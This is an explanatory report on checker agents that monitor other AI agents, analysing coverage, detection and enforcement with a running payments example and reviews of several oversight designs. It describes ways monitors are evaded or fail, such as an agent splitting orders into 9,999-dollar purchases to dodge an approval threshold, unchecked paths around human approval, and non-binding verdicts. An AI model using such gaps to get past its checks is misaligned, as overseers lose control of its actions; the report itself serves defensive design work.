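# Checker agents in multi-agent AI systems: whether they learn of unsafe actions and can stop them

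## What a checker agent does and the ways it can miss an unsafe action

A checker agent is an AI agent, or sometimes an ordinary program, that reviews what other AI agents do and approves, flags or blocks it. Developers add checkers to systems in which agents run commands, edit databases or pay bills without a person watching each step. A checker can fail by misjudging an action. Even a checker with good judgement can fail because the system never called it, because facts it needed were lost before they reached it, or because its warning had no effect.

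### Agents, tool calls and orchestrators

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text. Developers wrap it in software to let it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software "scaffolding" and defines an LLM agent as a model combined with the tools, memory and communication protocols that let it carry out tasks autonomously. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives a shorter definition, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

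The tool call matters most for checking. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how an application sends a model a prompt and a list of tools. The model can answer with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the values to use. The application then runs the matching code and sends back the result, and the model either finishes or makes another call. To move money, for example, the model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out. A checker can examine the request before the software acts on it.

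Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as several model instances that have separate conversation contexts and are coordinated through code. In a common layout, an orchestrator divides the task among worker agents. Reid and colleagues point out that the workers generally cannot see the whole task. Because the contexts are separate, one agent's findings reach another only through a handoff, meaning a message, a summary or a stored note.

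Checkers are also called verifiers, monitors, reviewers, validators, auditors or guards, and they vary widely in sophistication. A checker can be one line of code that compares an amount with a limit. It can also be an agent such as GuardAgent, which turns a safety request into code for checking another agent's actions, according to *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes supervisory agents that evaluate their peers' output and can suspend execution when a measured value crosses a threshold.

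A company might pay its suppliers through a system like this. An orchestrator assigns each of the day's invoices to a worker agent, which reads the correspondence and calls a payment tool. The company requires any transfer above $10,000 to have an approval that the finance department has confirmed. One worker proposes a $14,000 transfer. Someone claims in an email in the file that finance has approved it, but nobody has confirmed the claim. The transfer is unsafe under the company's rule, and a checker should block it.

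### When a check can happen

A checker can first usefully step in after the worker has requested the transfer and before the payment tool runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers trace the evidence behind agents' actions, lists what a check at this point can cover: whether the agent may use the tool at all, whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, and whether sensitive values come from a trusted source. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that works at this point. It reads the full conversation before passing or blocking each tool call that would change something, and a blocked call goes back to the worker with a note on what is missing. Calls that only read data skip the verifier.

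A check can also happen when one agent hands work to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or denies a coding agent's actions in place of a human, and that also runs when the agent delegates a task to a subagent and when the subagent returns its results. The classifier checks the task at delegation because the subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction as if it were the user's own request, so every task looks authorised from inside the subagent. If the task is unsafe, the classifier can deny the handoff. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history of actions, but those actions have already run, and the classifier can only attach a warning to the results.

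A checker can still read the log after the run ends. The survey assigns this kind of check to debugging, audit and recovery. In the payments pipeline, a nightly audit cannot stop the 14,000-dollar transfer, but it might find it and prompt someone to ask for the money back.

### Four ways to lose 14,000 dollars

**The checker never runs on the unsafe action.** If the developers attached the checker to the system's final output, it checks only a short report that all invoices are paid, several steps after the transfer went out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns of this problem in the company's toolkit for building agents: input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools they are attached to. OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

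An agent can avoid a checker that is triggered by a numerical threshold by splitting a large action into smaller ones. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, one agent requires approval for orders above 10,000 dollars, and another responds by splitting large orders into purchases of 9,999. Similarly, if the payments checker runs only when a single payment exceeds 10,000, it would miss a worker paying the supplier in two transfers of 7,000. Several products also deliberately leave some actions unchecked to save time and money. *PolicyGuide* (2026) states as a general theorem that the verifier must run before every point at which the agent could first break the rules.

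**The checker runs without the facts.** Here the trigger works, but the worker's note to the checker reads "supplier payment, approved by finance". The note omits the amount and the fact that the approval is unconfirmed. On that evidence, the checker can reasonably approve the payment. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that ordinary summaries and memory notes often keep a claim of authorisation but drop the word "unverified", even when no attacker is involved.

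Developers sometimes withhold information from the checker on purpose, too. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and tool results from what the classifier reads, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text from a hostile web page can influence it to approve an action. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

**The checker has the facts and judges wrongly.** It receives the amount, the limit and the unconfirmed email, and accepts the email as good enough. Anthropic found a similar problem when it examined its classifier's misses. In most of them, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then read too much into something the user had said. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Vague instructions also lead to wrong approvals.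 Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will rubber-stamp it.

**The checker objects, but the transfer goes ahead.** The verdict may be advisory, in which case the software records the objection and carries on, as self-critique loops do by default. Or the verdict may be binding in principle, but the software doesn't hold the transfer while waiting for it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports this problem in all five of the tested open-source agent frameworks that offer an approval step before an action. If a worker asks for approval and issues a transfer in the same step, the framework pauses the request for approval but runs the transfer, so a later rejection can't stop it. OpenAI's toolkit has a milder version of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input check runs alongside the agent by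 default, so the agent may already have used its tools when the check raises an alarm.

### Coverage, detection and enforcement

Three shares are enough to describe all this:

- Coverage (*c*) is the share of unsafe actions for which something calls the checker in time to stop them.
- Detection (*d*) is the share of the unsafe actions put to the checker that it judges unsafe.
- Enforcement (*e*) is the share of those unsafe verdicts that actually stop the action.

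A late check counts as a coverage failure if the system calls the checker only after the money has left. It counts as an enforcement failure if the system calls the checker before the transfer but doesn't hold the money while the checker works.

Each share counts only the actions that got through the step before it, so the share of unsafe actions stopped is simply the product:

P(stopped | unsafe) = P(called | unsafe) × P(flagged | unsafe, called) × P(halted | unsafe, called, flagged) = *c* × *d* × *e*

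This is the chain rule of probability, which does not require the three steps to be independent. If *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.5, then out of 100 unsafe transfers, the checker receives 80 and flags 72, and the system halts 36. Of the 64 that go out, the checker never received 20, approved 8 and flagged the other 36. The table shows what happens if the developers perfect one step and leave the others unchanged.

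| Pipeline | *c* | *d* | *e* | Stopped out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Perfect detection | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Perfect coverage | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Perfect enforcement | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 72 |

A flawless judge would stop four more transfers, while making the existing judge's verdicts binding would stop 36 more. A small gain in *d* raises the share of unsafe actions stopped by *c* × *e* times that gain, here 0.4. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, derives the same relation for agents that audit their own plans. With detection *p_d* and enforcement *p_e*, attacks succeed at a rate of at least 1 − *p_d* × *p_e*, so a better detector lowers this bound only in proportion to *p_e*. Wang's formula omits coverage because the audit is a fixed step in those agents' loop.

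The table simplifies by changing one share while holding the other two fixed. In a real pipeline, changing one may also change the others. For example, wider coverage sends the checker kinds of transfers it has not handled before, and it may judge them less accurately than the old ones.

A second checker helps less if it misses the same unsafe transfers as the first. Two checkers that each stop 36% of unsafe transfers would together stop 59% if their failures were fully independent. But if the same trigger calls both, both miss the same 20 transfers. Their judgements may also fail together. Bisconti and colleagues argue that supervisory models built on the same foundations as the agents they monitor can inherit those agents' biases.

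### Missing facts show up as poor detection

The product has no separate term for information. A checker that approves the 14,000 dollars because nobody told it the amount has still let through an unsafe action it was asked to check, so the miss counts against *d*, just as a bad judgement would. Missing information can lower *d* a lot. Hu gave monitors the same risky actions with the same claim of authorisation, once with the claim marked as unverified and once without that mark. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, approved 5% of the actions with the mark and 60% without it. Its *d* fell from 0.95 to 0.40, although the checker itself had not changed.

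If that monitor ran in the payments pipeline and half of the handoffs dropped the marking, detection would be about 0.68, the average of the two figures, and the pipeline would stop 27 out of 100 unsafe transfers. A developer who looked only at the misses might well buy a better model, even though the fault lies in the summaries.

### False alarms and published catch rates

An unsafe action that a checker lets through is a false negative, and a safe action it blocks is a false positive. The product *c* × *d* × *e* leaves out false positives. A checker that blocked every payment would have perfect detection, so *d* means little without the false-positive rate.

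Anthropic reports both error rates for its two-stage classifier. The fast first stage, tuned to err toward blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first flags. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% figure is based on only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

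Suppose the payments checker had these rates and received 10,000 transfers, ten of them unsafe. The full classifier would block about eight of the unsafe transfers and about 40 legitimate ones. The first stage alone would catch roughly one more unsafe transfer but hold up about 800 more legitimate ones. Few finance departments would accept that many extra delays to stop one more unsafe transfer. False alarms can also weaken enforcement when a person makes the final decision. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see and stop paying close attention over time.

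A published catch rate often measures only *d*. Anthropic's 17% miss rate implies that the classifier caught 83% of the dangerous actions it judged, but it doesn't show how many dangerous actions never reach the classifier. Someone who read that the payments checker "catches 90%" would expect 10 of 100 unsafe transfers to go out, but in the worked example 64 do. Reporting only the end result hides how well a system detects unsafe actions. Wang notes that a system that detects 90% of attacks but never halts gets the same score as one that detects nothing.

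To tell these cases apart, the company needs to know how many unsafe transfers there were, how many of them the checker received, how many it flagged and how many the system halted. The checker's log can help count the flagged transfers, but it has no entry for a transfer that nobody sent to the checker. Measuring coverage therefore requires a separate record of everything the payment tool did.

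## How checker agents are built and what calls them

A developer could build the payments checker in several ways, and the choice determines which transfers the checker receives. Some systems start a check whenever an agent takes a certain kind of action. Others check every message, wait for another agent to ask for help, or look only at finished work. Systems also differ in what happens to an action by default when the checker doesn't object or doesn't answer.

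### Rules that fire on an event

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small programming language for rules about what an agent may do. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and an enforcement step. A rule for the payments pipeline might read:

```
rule @hold_large_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    amount_over(10000)
    !finance_approval_confirmed
enforce
    user_inspection
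end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When a worker requests a transfer, AgentSpec interrupts the agent's loop before the payment tool runs and evaluates the two conditions. Each condition is a short function that receives the user's request and the history of the run, including the planned action. If both return true, as they should for the 14,000-dollar transfer, the software pauses the agent and asks a person whether to proceed. The transfer waits until the person answers and goes ahead only if they approve it.

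The developer can choose a different enforcement step. `stop` ends the run, and `invoke_action` runs an action the developer picked beforehand, such as slowing a car down. `llm_self_examine` sends the rule violation back to the agent's own model so that it can plan another action. This is the weakest option, because the model that proposed the transfer also determines how to respond to the violation.

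The worker can't decide whether the check happens, but the check depends heavily on how well the rules are written. If no rule names an action, the action runs. A worker that can also pay through the bank's website would never trigger a rule about `Transfer`, which is the kind of gap that PolicyGuide's theorem does not allow. A badly written condition can also let an action through unnoticed. If `finance_approval_confirmed` only searches for the word "approved", the email in the file satisfies it and the payment goes through. Conditions that read the history can help against split payments by adding up everything a worker has sent to one supplier, but they miss the combined total if two workers each pay 7,000 dollars, because each worker has a separate history.

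Wang and colleagues tested safety directly by giving a coding agent 750 risky instructions from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of unsafe code in 25 categories. They wrote one rule per category, based on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. They report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions, but the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw it had been told to include. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs by hand and released 58 of them as harmless.

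A second test, on a simulated household robot, had a clearer baseline. Without rules, the robot carried out 79% of the hazardous tasks in the worst category, breaking and dropping things. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

These results show how well the rules work when someone has foreseen the danger. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented five of eight traffic violations in a driving test. One generated rule about lit candles didn't check whether the robot was picking up a lit candle. Another banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Evaluating the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted about 25 seconds for the coding agent.

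### Guards on every message

*QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that intercepts every message between agents and every tool call, so no one has to choose which events to check. The guard allows or denies each message or call before it takes effect. In the payments pipeline, it would check the worker's note "supplier payment, approved by finance" on its way to another agent, and later the transfer itself.

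Before the system starts, a language model translates the company's written policy into logical rules about true-or-false statements, called predicates. The payments rule would become: NOT (over_limit AND NOT approval_confirmed). Four components then handle each message or call:

1. The state tracker updates the predicates. Evaluating all of them every time would be too expensive, so it picks the five closest in meaning to the new message and adds any that the rules for the requested tool depend on. A model decides which of these are now true. The rest keep their old values.
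2. The threat watcher raises or lowers a suspicion level for the agent, from 0 (trusted) to 4 (critical).
3. The policy verifier works out which rules the current values break.
4. The referee reads the broken rules, the recent history and the suspicion level, and gives the verdict. A small model rules first, and a stronger model must confirm any denial. The agent receives the reason for a denial and can try again.

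The logic in step 3 is exact, but a language model supplies its facts. If the state tracker relies on a false note from the worker and sets approval_confirmed to true, the verifier will apply its rules correctly to that value and find that the transfer breaks none of them. The wrong value stays in place until the tracker changes it.

The referee can also overrule the logic. In one worked example, the tracker wrongly marks a temporary log file as critical, and the referee sensibly lets the agent delete it. The referee could also let a real violation through in the same way.

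The guard allows anything the policy doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that creates thousands of empty files to exhaust the system's resources. The guard allowed this because the policy had no rule about resource use. They don't specify what happens if one of the guard's models fails to respond.

In tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless variants, QuadSentinel blocked 85.2% of the harmful tasks and 2.3% of the harmless ones. ShieldAgent, an earlier guard that checks only tool calls, blocked 77.7% and 3.9%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because QuadSentinel was guarding a multi-agent system, Magentic-One, while ShieldAgent was guarding a single model.

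A closer baseline is Magentic-One with the policy written into its prompt, which blocked 82.4% of harmful tasks and 5.2% of harmless ones. QuadSentinel's four extra components raised detection by less than three points and roughly halved the false alarms. On ST-WebAgentBench, a set of web tasks in business software, both methods caught 84.2% of unsafe cases with GPT-4o, but the prompt also blocked 24.2% of safe cases, against 3.4% for QuadSentinel. With Qwen3, QuadSentinel caught 72.9% of unsafe cases and the prompt caught 83.3%. The main benefit of QuadSentinel's design seems to be fewer false alarms.

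When Yang and colleagues replaced the two-stage referee with a single one, the guard blocked every harmful AgentHarm task but also 34.1% of the harmless ones. The percentages fit a test of 88 harmful and 88 harmless tasks. If that was the test size, the single referee blocked all 88 harmful tasks and 30 harmless ones, while the two-stage referee blocked 75 harmful tasks and 2 harmless ones. The second stage would have let through 28 more harmless tasks, but also 13 more harmful ones. It could not have caught anything new, because the stronger model receives only what the weaker one has marked for denial.

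Checking every event also takes more computation and time than checking selected events. QuadSentinel nearly doubled the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) and added a third to the running time.

### Higher tiers that wait for a flag

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes TAO, a hierarchy in which weaker reviewers refer cases to stronger ones. TAO uses language models to assess medical cases, in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. A recruiter chooses the roles for each case, and a router assigns them to three tiers, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third.

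The lowest tier reads the case first. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasons, and an escalation flag η that is either 1 or 0. If a higher tier has any agents, the case moves from tier *t* to tier *t* + 1 under this condition:

(η = 1 for at least one agent, or η = 1 for the tier's consensus) AND tier *t* + 1 accepts the case

Without a flag, the process ends at the lower tier. A final model writes the assessment from that tier's opinions, and the specialist the system has already recruited never receives the case. The risk level does not move a case by itself, so if an agent called a case critical but left the flag at 0, the case could stay at the lower tier. The prompt includes an instruction to escalate when unsure, but nothing outside the tier enforces it.

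The share of unsafe cases that the higher tier takes on is therefore the lower tier's flagging rate multiplied by the higher tier's acceptance rate. Kim and colleagues found that the second tier accepted 85.0% of escalations and the third accepted 70.1%. If the payments company used this design and a junior checker flagged 80 out of 100 unsafe transfers, a senior checker with the same 85% acceptance rate would take on 68, and its skill would make no difference to the other 32. The real figure might be better, because the tiers discuss a case before the higher one turns it down, and some rejected escalations may have been unnecessary. But the acceptance rates don't account for dangerous cases that the lower tier never flagged.

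The researchers tested TAO on five healthcare safety benchmarks. These measure the safety of a system's answers, so there is no action for the checker to stop. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TAO scored 62.0% on ethical decisions in medical triage, against 57.1% for the best alternatives, and 64.6% against 60.6% on prompts that clinicians and others designed to provoke bad answers. On two other benchmarks it led by about a point or less, which is within the reported spread.

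The fifth result, on MedSafetyBench, is hard to interpret. The paper defines the score as a measure of harmfulness, so lower is safer, but it treats TAO's 4.85, the highest score of any method tested, as the best. If the definition is right, TAO did worst on this benchmark.

This also makes it harder to interpret an experiment that used the same benchmark to test how much each tier matters. Removing the first tier changed the score most, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it matters most. But removing the first tier also took out three agents, while removing the third took out only one.

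Two other experiments fit the idea that the system's safety depends on the lowest tier. Using the strongest models only in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, and better than using them only in the top tier. When the researchers told some agents to play down risks and resist escalating, safety scores fell as the number of such agents grew, but stayed above those of two rival systems.

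TAO can also ask a human for help. In a study with six doctors and 20 triage cases, it got 8 cases right (40%) on its own and 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback. The doctors averaged 51.8%.

### Checks on finished work

A check can also start when a worker hands in its result. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a planner divides the task into subtasks and writes the tests for each one before any work begins. Some tests are Python code that checks, for example, whether the output has the right format. Others are criteria in plain English for a model to judge. The worker does its subtask without seeing the overall task, and the verifier then runs the tests on the output.

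A subtask fails if any of its tests fails, and only results that pass go to the next worker. The worker gets the error messages and has three attempts by default. If every attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts over. After five rounds without success, the system reports failure.

This strict default protects the next subtask but not the outside world. If the subtask is "pay invoice 12", the tests run after the payment, and a retry could pay the supplier twice. The tests also miss anything the planner overlooked. If the planner forgets the approval rule, it writes no test for it, and the verifier is unlikely to notice because it receives only the output and the tests.

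Xu and colleagues measured only task quality, on five benchmarks of question answering, programming and mathematics. GPT-4.1 did the planning and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the work. The most informative baseline was a similar multi-agent system whose verifier received the subtask's instruction instead of specially written tests.

| Benchmark | VeriMAP | Generic verifier | GPT-4.1 alone, with tools |
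|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions across documents) | 78.2% | 77.6% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 93.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 40.5% | 28.4% | 36.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 41.2% | 29.0% | 40.8% |

The written tests beat the generic verifier by 12 points on the two hardest benchmarks. But on the Olympiad problems, GPT-4.1 working alone did almost as well as VeriMAP, so the tests mostly recovered what the system had lost by splitting the problem among weaker workers. The advantage also depends on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG and the generic verifier scored 79.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that planning such a task well may be harder than answering it.

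Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system in which a worker cannot declare its own task finished. It submits a completion claim with evidence, and a separate verifier accepts the claim only if eleven conditions all hold. These include agreement with the task's objective, sufficient evidence, a clearly named owner, up-to-date information and the absence of a veto. The verifier has read-only access to the work, because it might otherwise quietly repair a bad result and approve its own repair.

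The verifier has four possible outcomes. "Success" means the verifier accepts the claim. "Blocked" means someone can still fix the problem, but the task needs a named owner and a next step before it can return. "Failed" means the current attempt cannot safely continue. "Skipped" means the verifier did not release the claim and the system has not yet decided what to do about it. Only success counts as completion. If the evidence is weak or the verification never ran, the task stays open, a default that engineers call fail-closed.

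In the payments pipeline, this gate could reject the worker's report that all invoices are paid if the report lacked proof of finance's approval. The transfer would already have gone out, but someone might discover the problem before the nightly audit.

Nguyen and Tran report logs from one implementation, with no baseline, and don't claim a safety benefit or better work. Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) were successes. This rate is weak evidence about real use, because only 17 events came from production, and 8 of those were blocked. Most of the rest came from a single reporting cluster.

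The logs contain 69 production tasks. Eleven had at least one verification event, including all four that were recorded as complete. Many of the other 58 may never have reached the point where an agent claimed they were complete, so the 16% of tasks with a verification event is not a measure of coverage.

Nguyen and Tran also ran a second checker that had no power to block anything. It objected 518 times, and only two of the objections were correct by the study's own measure. They kept it advisory. If its verdicts had been binding, it would have delayed a lot of work for almost no benefit.

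### Checks that an action is valid

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) uses a fixed program as its checker instead of a second model. The program checks each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or file edit after the agent writes it and before it takes effect. It has access to the action's text, the installed tools and the current file, but has no information about what the agent intends.

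The program makes three checks on a command. It runs the shell's own parser to check the syntax, looks up whether the named tool exists, and compares each option with the tool's help text. If either of the first two checks fails, the program blocks the command. An option missing from the help text produces only a warning, because help texts are often incomplete. If a tool has no usable help text, the program skips the comparison and lets the command through.

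Althoubi tested this on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. A fifth of the commands were valid, and the rest had deliberate errors. The best version flagged 95.8% of the invalid commands and 7.0% of the valid ones, taking a few milliseconds per command. A baseline that checked only whether the tool exists caught 25.5% of the invalid commands.

But the 95.8% includes warnings. The blocking checks alone caught 50% of invalid commands, with no false alarms, so an agent that ignored every warning could still run the other half. The shell would normally have rejected the blocked commands anyway, so blocking them mostly saves a failed attempt.

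The check matters more for edits, because a wrong edit can appear to succeed. Suppose an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone has since added a line near the top. The edit overwrites the wrong lines without raising an error. In a test with 640 edits to 224 Python files, edits by line number corrupted the file 99.1% of the time when the lines had shifted. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never went wrong silently. If the text had changed, they failed to match and the agent got an error it could act on.

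Althoubi's editing tool builds on this. It requires a long enough quotation and rejects the edit if the quotation could match more than one place. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It also rejects some edits that would have been fine, but the agent can try those again.

These tests measure reliability, meaning whether an action is valid and reaches the right target, but not whether it is harmful. A correctly typed command to delete a customer database would pass, and a similar check on the payment tool would pass the $14,000 transfer if the request was well formed. A company would still need a separate checker to decide whether the action should happen. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and isn't trying to get around the check.

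The table compares the designs, with the two checks on finished work in separate rows.

| System | Trigger | Evidence | Verdict | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | An event named in a rule | User's request, run history and planned action | Stop, ask a person, run a preset action or ask the model to replan | Action runs if no rule applies |
| QuadSentinel | Every message and tool call | New message or call, recent history, predicates and suspicion level | Allow, or deny with a reason | Action runs if it breaks no listed rule |
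| Tiered Agentic Oversight | A flag from the tier below, if the next tier accepts | The case and the lower tier's opinions | Risk level, recommendation and escalation flag | Lower tier's opinion stands if nobody raises a flag |
| VeriMAP | A worker's finished subtask | Output and the planner's tests | Pass or fail | Without a pass, the system retries, replans and finally reports failure |
| Verify-gated completion | A worker's claim to be done | Claim, supporting evidence and task records | Success, blocked, failed or skipped | Task stays open until all conditions hold |
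| Look Before You Leap | Every command or edit | Action text, installed tools and current file | Admit, warn or refuse | Doubtful commands run, with or without a warning; ambiguous edits do not |

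## Mathematical results on when a checker must be called

Some of the designs above call the checker on every action, and others only on selected ones. Mathematical results establish whether selective calls can be enough. They build on a principle that security researchers developed for shared military computers.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the concept of a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

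Anderson showed that a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635, did not meet the second requirement. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved this, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

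Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a version of the principle for AI agents. A monitor prevents every violation of a rule if four conditions hold:

1. Every effect on the outside world passes through a point where the monitor can hold it.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so the monitor's record is correct when it decides.
3. The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
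4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor itself, stops the action.

The proof goes through the run step by step. At the start, no action has been taken, so the rule is unbroken. Each action the monitor releases leaves it unbroken, and a blocked action changes nothing.

The second condition matters because agents often make several tool calls at once. Suppose the payments company limits each supplier to 10,000 dollars a day, and two workers each request 7,000 dollars for the same supplier at the same moment. If the monitor checks both requests against a total of zero, it releases both and the limit is exceeded. *Agenra* (2026) presents a mathematically verified program for authorising tool calls, but its formal results assume one call at a time, so they do not cover this case.

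The first condition is hard to meet in practice. Khan built a separate gate to repair the approval steps that failed in agent frameworks, but the gate's guarantee holds only if every path to a side effect goes through it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a lower-level check on the requests a running tool makes to the operating system. This check can block a harmful operation hidden inside a command that looked harmless.

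### Which actions need a check

Many company policies prescribe an order of steps as well as forbidding certain actions. An appendix to *PolicyGuide* works out when the system must call a checker to enforce such a policy. It uses three definitions:

- A partial sequence of events *s* is **valid** if it could still continue into a complete run that follows the policy.
- A **reachable first deviation** is a pair (*s*, *x*). Here *s* is a valid sequence that can occur, *x* is something the agent could do next, and *s* followed by *x* is no longer valid.
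- A **firing schedule** is the rule for when the system calls the checker. It covers the deviation (*s*, *x*) if the system calls the checker after *s* and before *x* takes effect.

The theorem assumes an ideal, binding checker. When the system calls it, it permits an action exactly when the resulting sequence is valid, and an action it rejects cannot happen. In the terms used earlier, detection and enforcement are both 1. Theorem 1 then reads:

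Every run stays valid if and only if the schedule covers every reachable first deviation.

The "if" half follows by induction from the empty sequence, which is valid. Customers' replies and tool results cannot break the agent's obligations, so only the agent's own actions can make a valid sequence invalid. Any action that would do so is a first deviation, so the schedule calls the checker, which stops it. The sequence therefore remains valid after every step.

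For the "only if" half, suppose the schedule misses one deviation (*s*, *x*). Some run can reach *s*, because the ideal checker permits all the valid steps that lead there. The agent can then do *x* unchecked, which makes the run invalid.

The theorem allows a schedule to skip the check before any action that could never be a first deviation, but the schedule must cover every deviation that could occur. A pipeline with coverage *c* = 0.999 may work well in practice and still have no guarantee, because it misses one rare kind of unsafe action.

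A later check cannot repair a missed deviation. If further steps could make the sequence valid again, the longer sequence could be extended to a complete, compliant run. The sequence at the deviation could also be extended to that run, so it would already have been valid, which contradicts the definition of a deviation.

Suppose a telephone company requires its agent to confirm a caller's identity, discuss the account, get the caller's agreement to a price and change the plan, in that order. The agent skips the identity check, reads out the last bill, gets a "yes" and requests the change. The system calls the checker only for changes to the database. If the checker receives only the change request, it finds a real account and an available plan, and approves. An ideal checker that received the full conversation would block the change, but a stranger may already have heard the bill.

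The result depends on the wording of the policy. If the company required the identity check only before a plan change, the agent could read out the bill first and still confirm the caller's identity in time. The first deviation would then be changing the plan without confirming identity, and a checker with the full conversation could stop it. Checking only database changes is enough for rules of this kind, but not for rules that an earlier step could break. Similarly, a coding product that leaves file edits unchecked cannot enforce a rule that an edit could break.

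### A test in customer service

The *PolicyGuide* system turns a written policy into a graph of required steps. A verifier tracks where each request stands in the graph and tells the agent what to do next. The tests simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The main measure, PASS^4, is the share of tasks in which the agent succeeds on all four attempts.

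| Domain | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the three | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

PolicyGuard, the verifier described earlier that checks only calls that change something, did almost as well as PolicyGuide in the first two domains, and the differences there could easily be chance. In telecom it barely helped. This fits the theorem, because 54% of the telecom rules require steps in a particular order, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. Many telecom tasks consist of guiding a customer through phone repairs, and the agent may never change the database.

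But the better coverage from extra verifier calls probably explains only a small part of the telecom gain. A version that called the verifier as often as the full system did, but gave it the policy as plain text instead of a graph of the procedure, scored 0.35 on 40 telecom tasks. PolicyGuard scored 0.325 on the same tasks, and the full system scored 0.675.

PASS^4 also depends mainly on the final result, so an agent can score well even if it skips a required step. Two of the researchers therefore listed the required steps for the telecom tasks and examined 160 runs of each system. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right result and completed every required step in 56.2% of runs, compared with 17.5% with no checker and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

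The theorem doesn't cover the tested system, for two reasons. First, the verifier normally runs once after each customer message, and the agent can take several actions before the next one. Second, much of the verifier's guidance is advisory. The software removes the first unauthorised database change and sends the agent a correction, but it then stops blocking changes until the customer's next message, so the agent can make the change by repeating the request. If the verifier crashes, the agent continues without it. Even this partial checking made conversations take five to six times as long.

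### Searching a workflow for ways around approval

When developers fix the possible order of steps in advance, they can look for missing approvals before the system runs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for four common agent frameworks. The tool reads the developer's code and draws a graph in which each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and each arrow is a permitted move to another step.

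Agentproof checks whether every path to the payment tool goes through human approval. It deletes every human-approval node and searches from the start along the remaining arrows. If the search still reaches the payment tool, some path avoids approval, and Agentproof prints that path for the developer. Suppose the normal route is start → read invoice → human approval → pay, and someone has added a shortcut for urgent invoices. With the approval node deleted, the search still finds start → read invoice → urgent → pay. The check takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph.

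The tool can also check rules about order. It turns each rule into a small state machine that tracks how much of the rule the run has satisfied, then searches every combination of a step in the graph and a state of the machine. In one workflow, this search found a missing human review that ten random test runs had not exposed. The rules still need careful wording. One example rule requires approval to follow a deployment, so read literally, it would accept software that was approved only after it went live.

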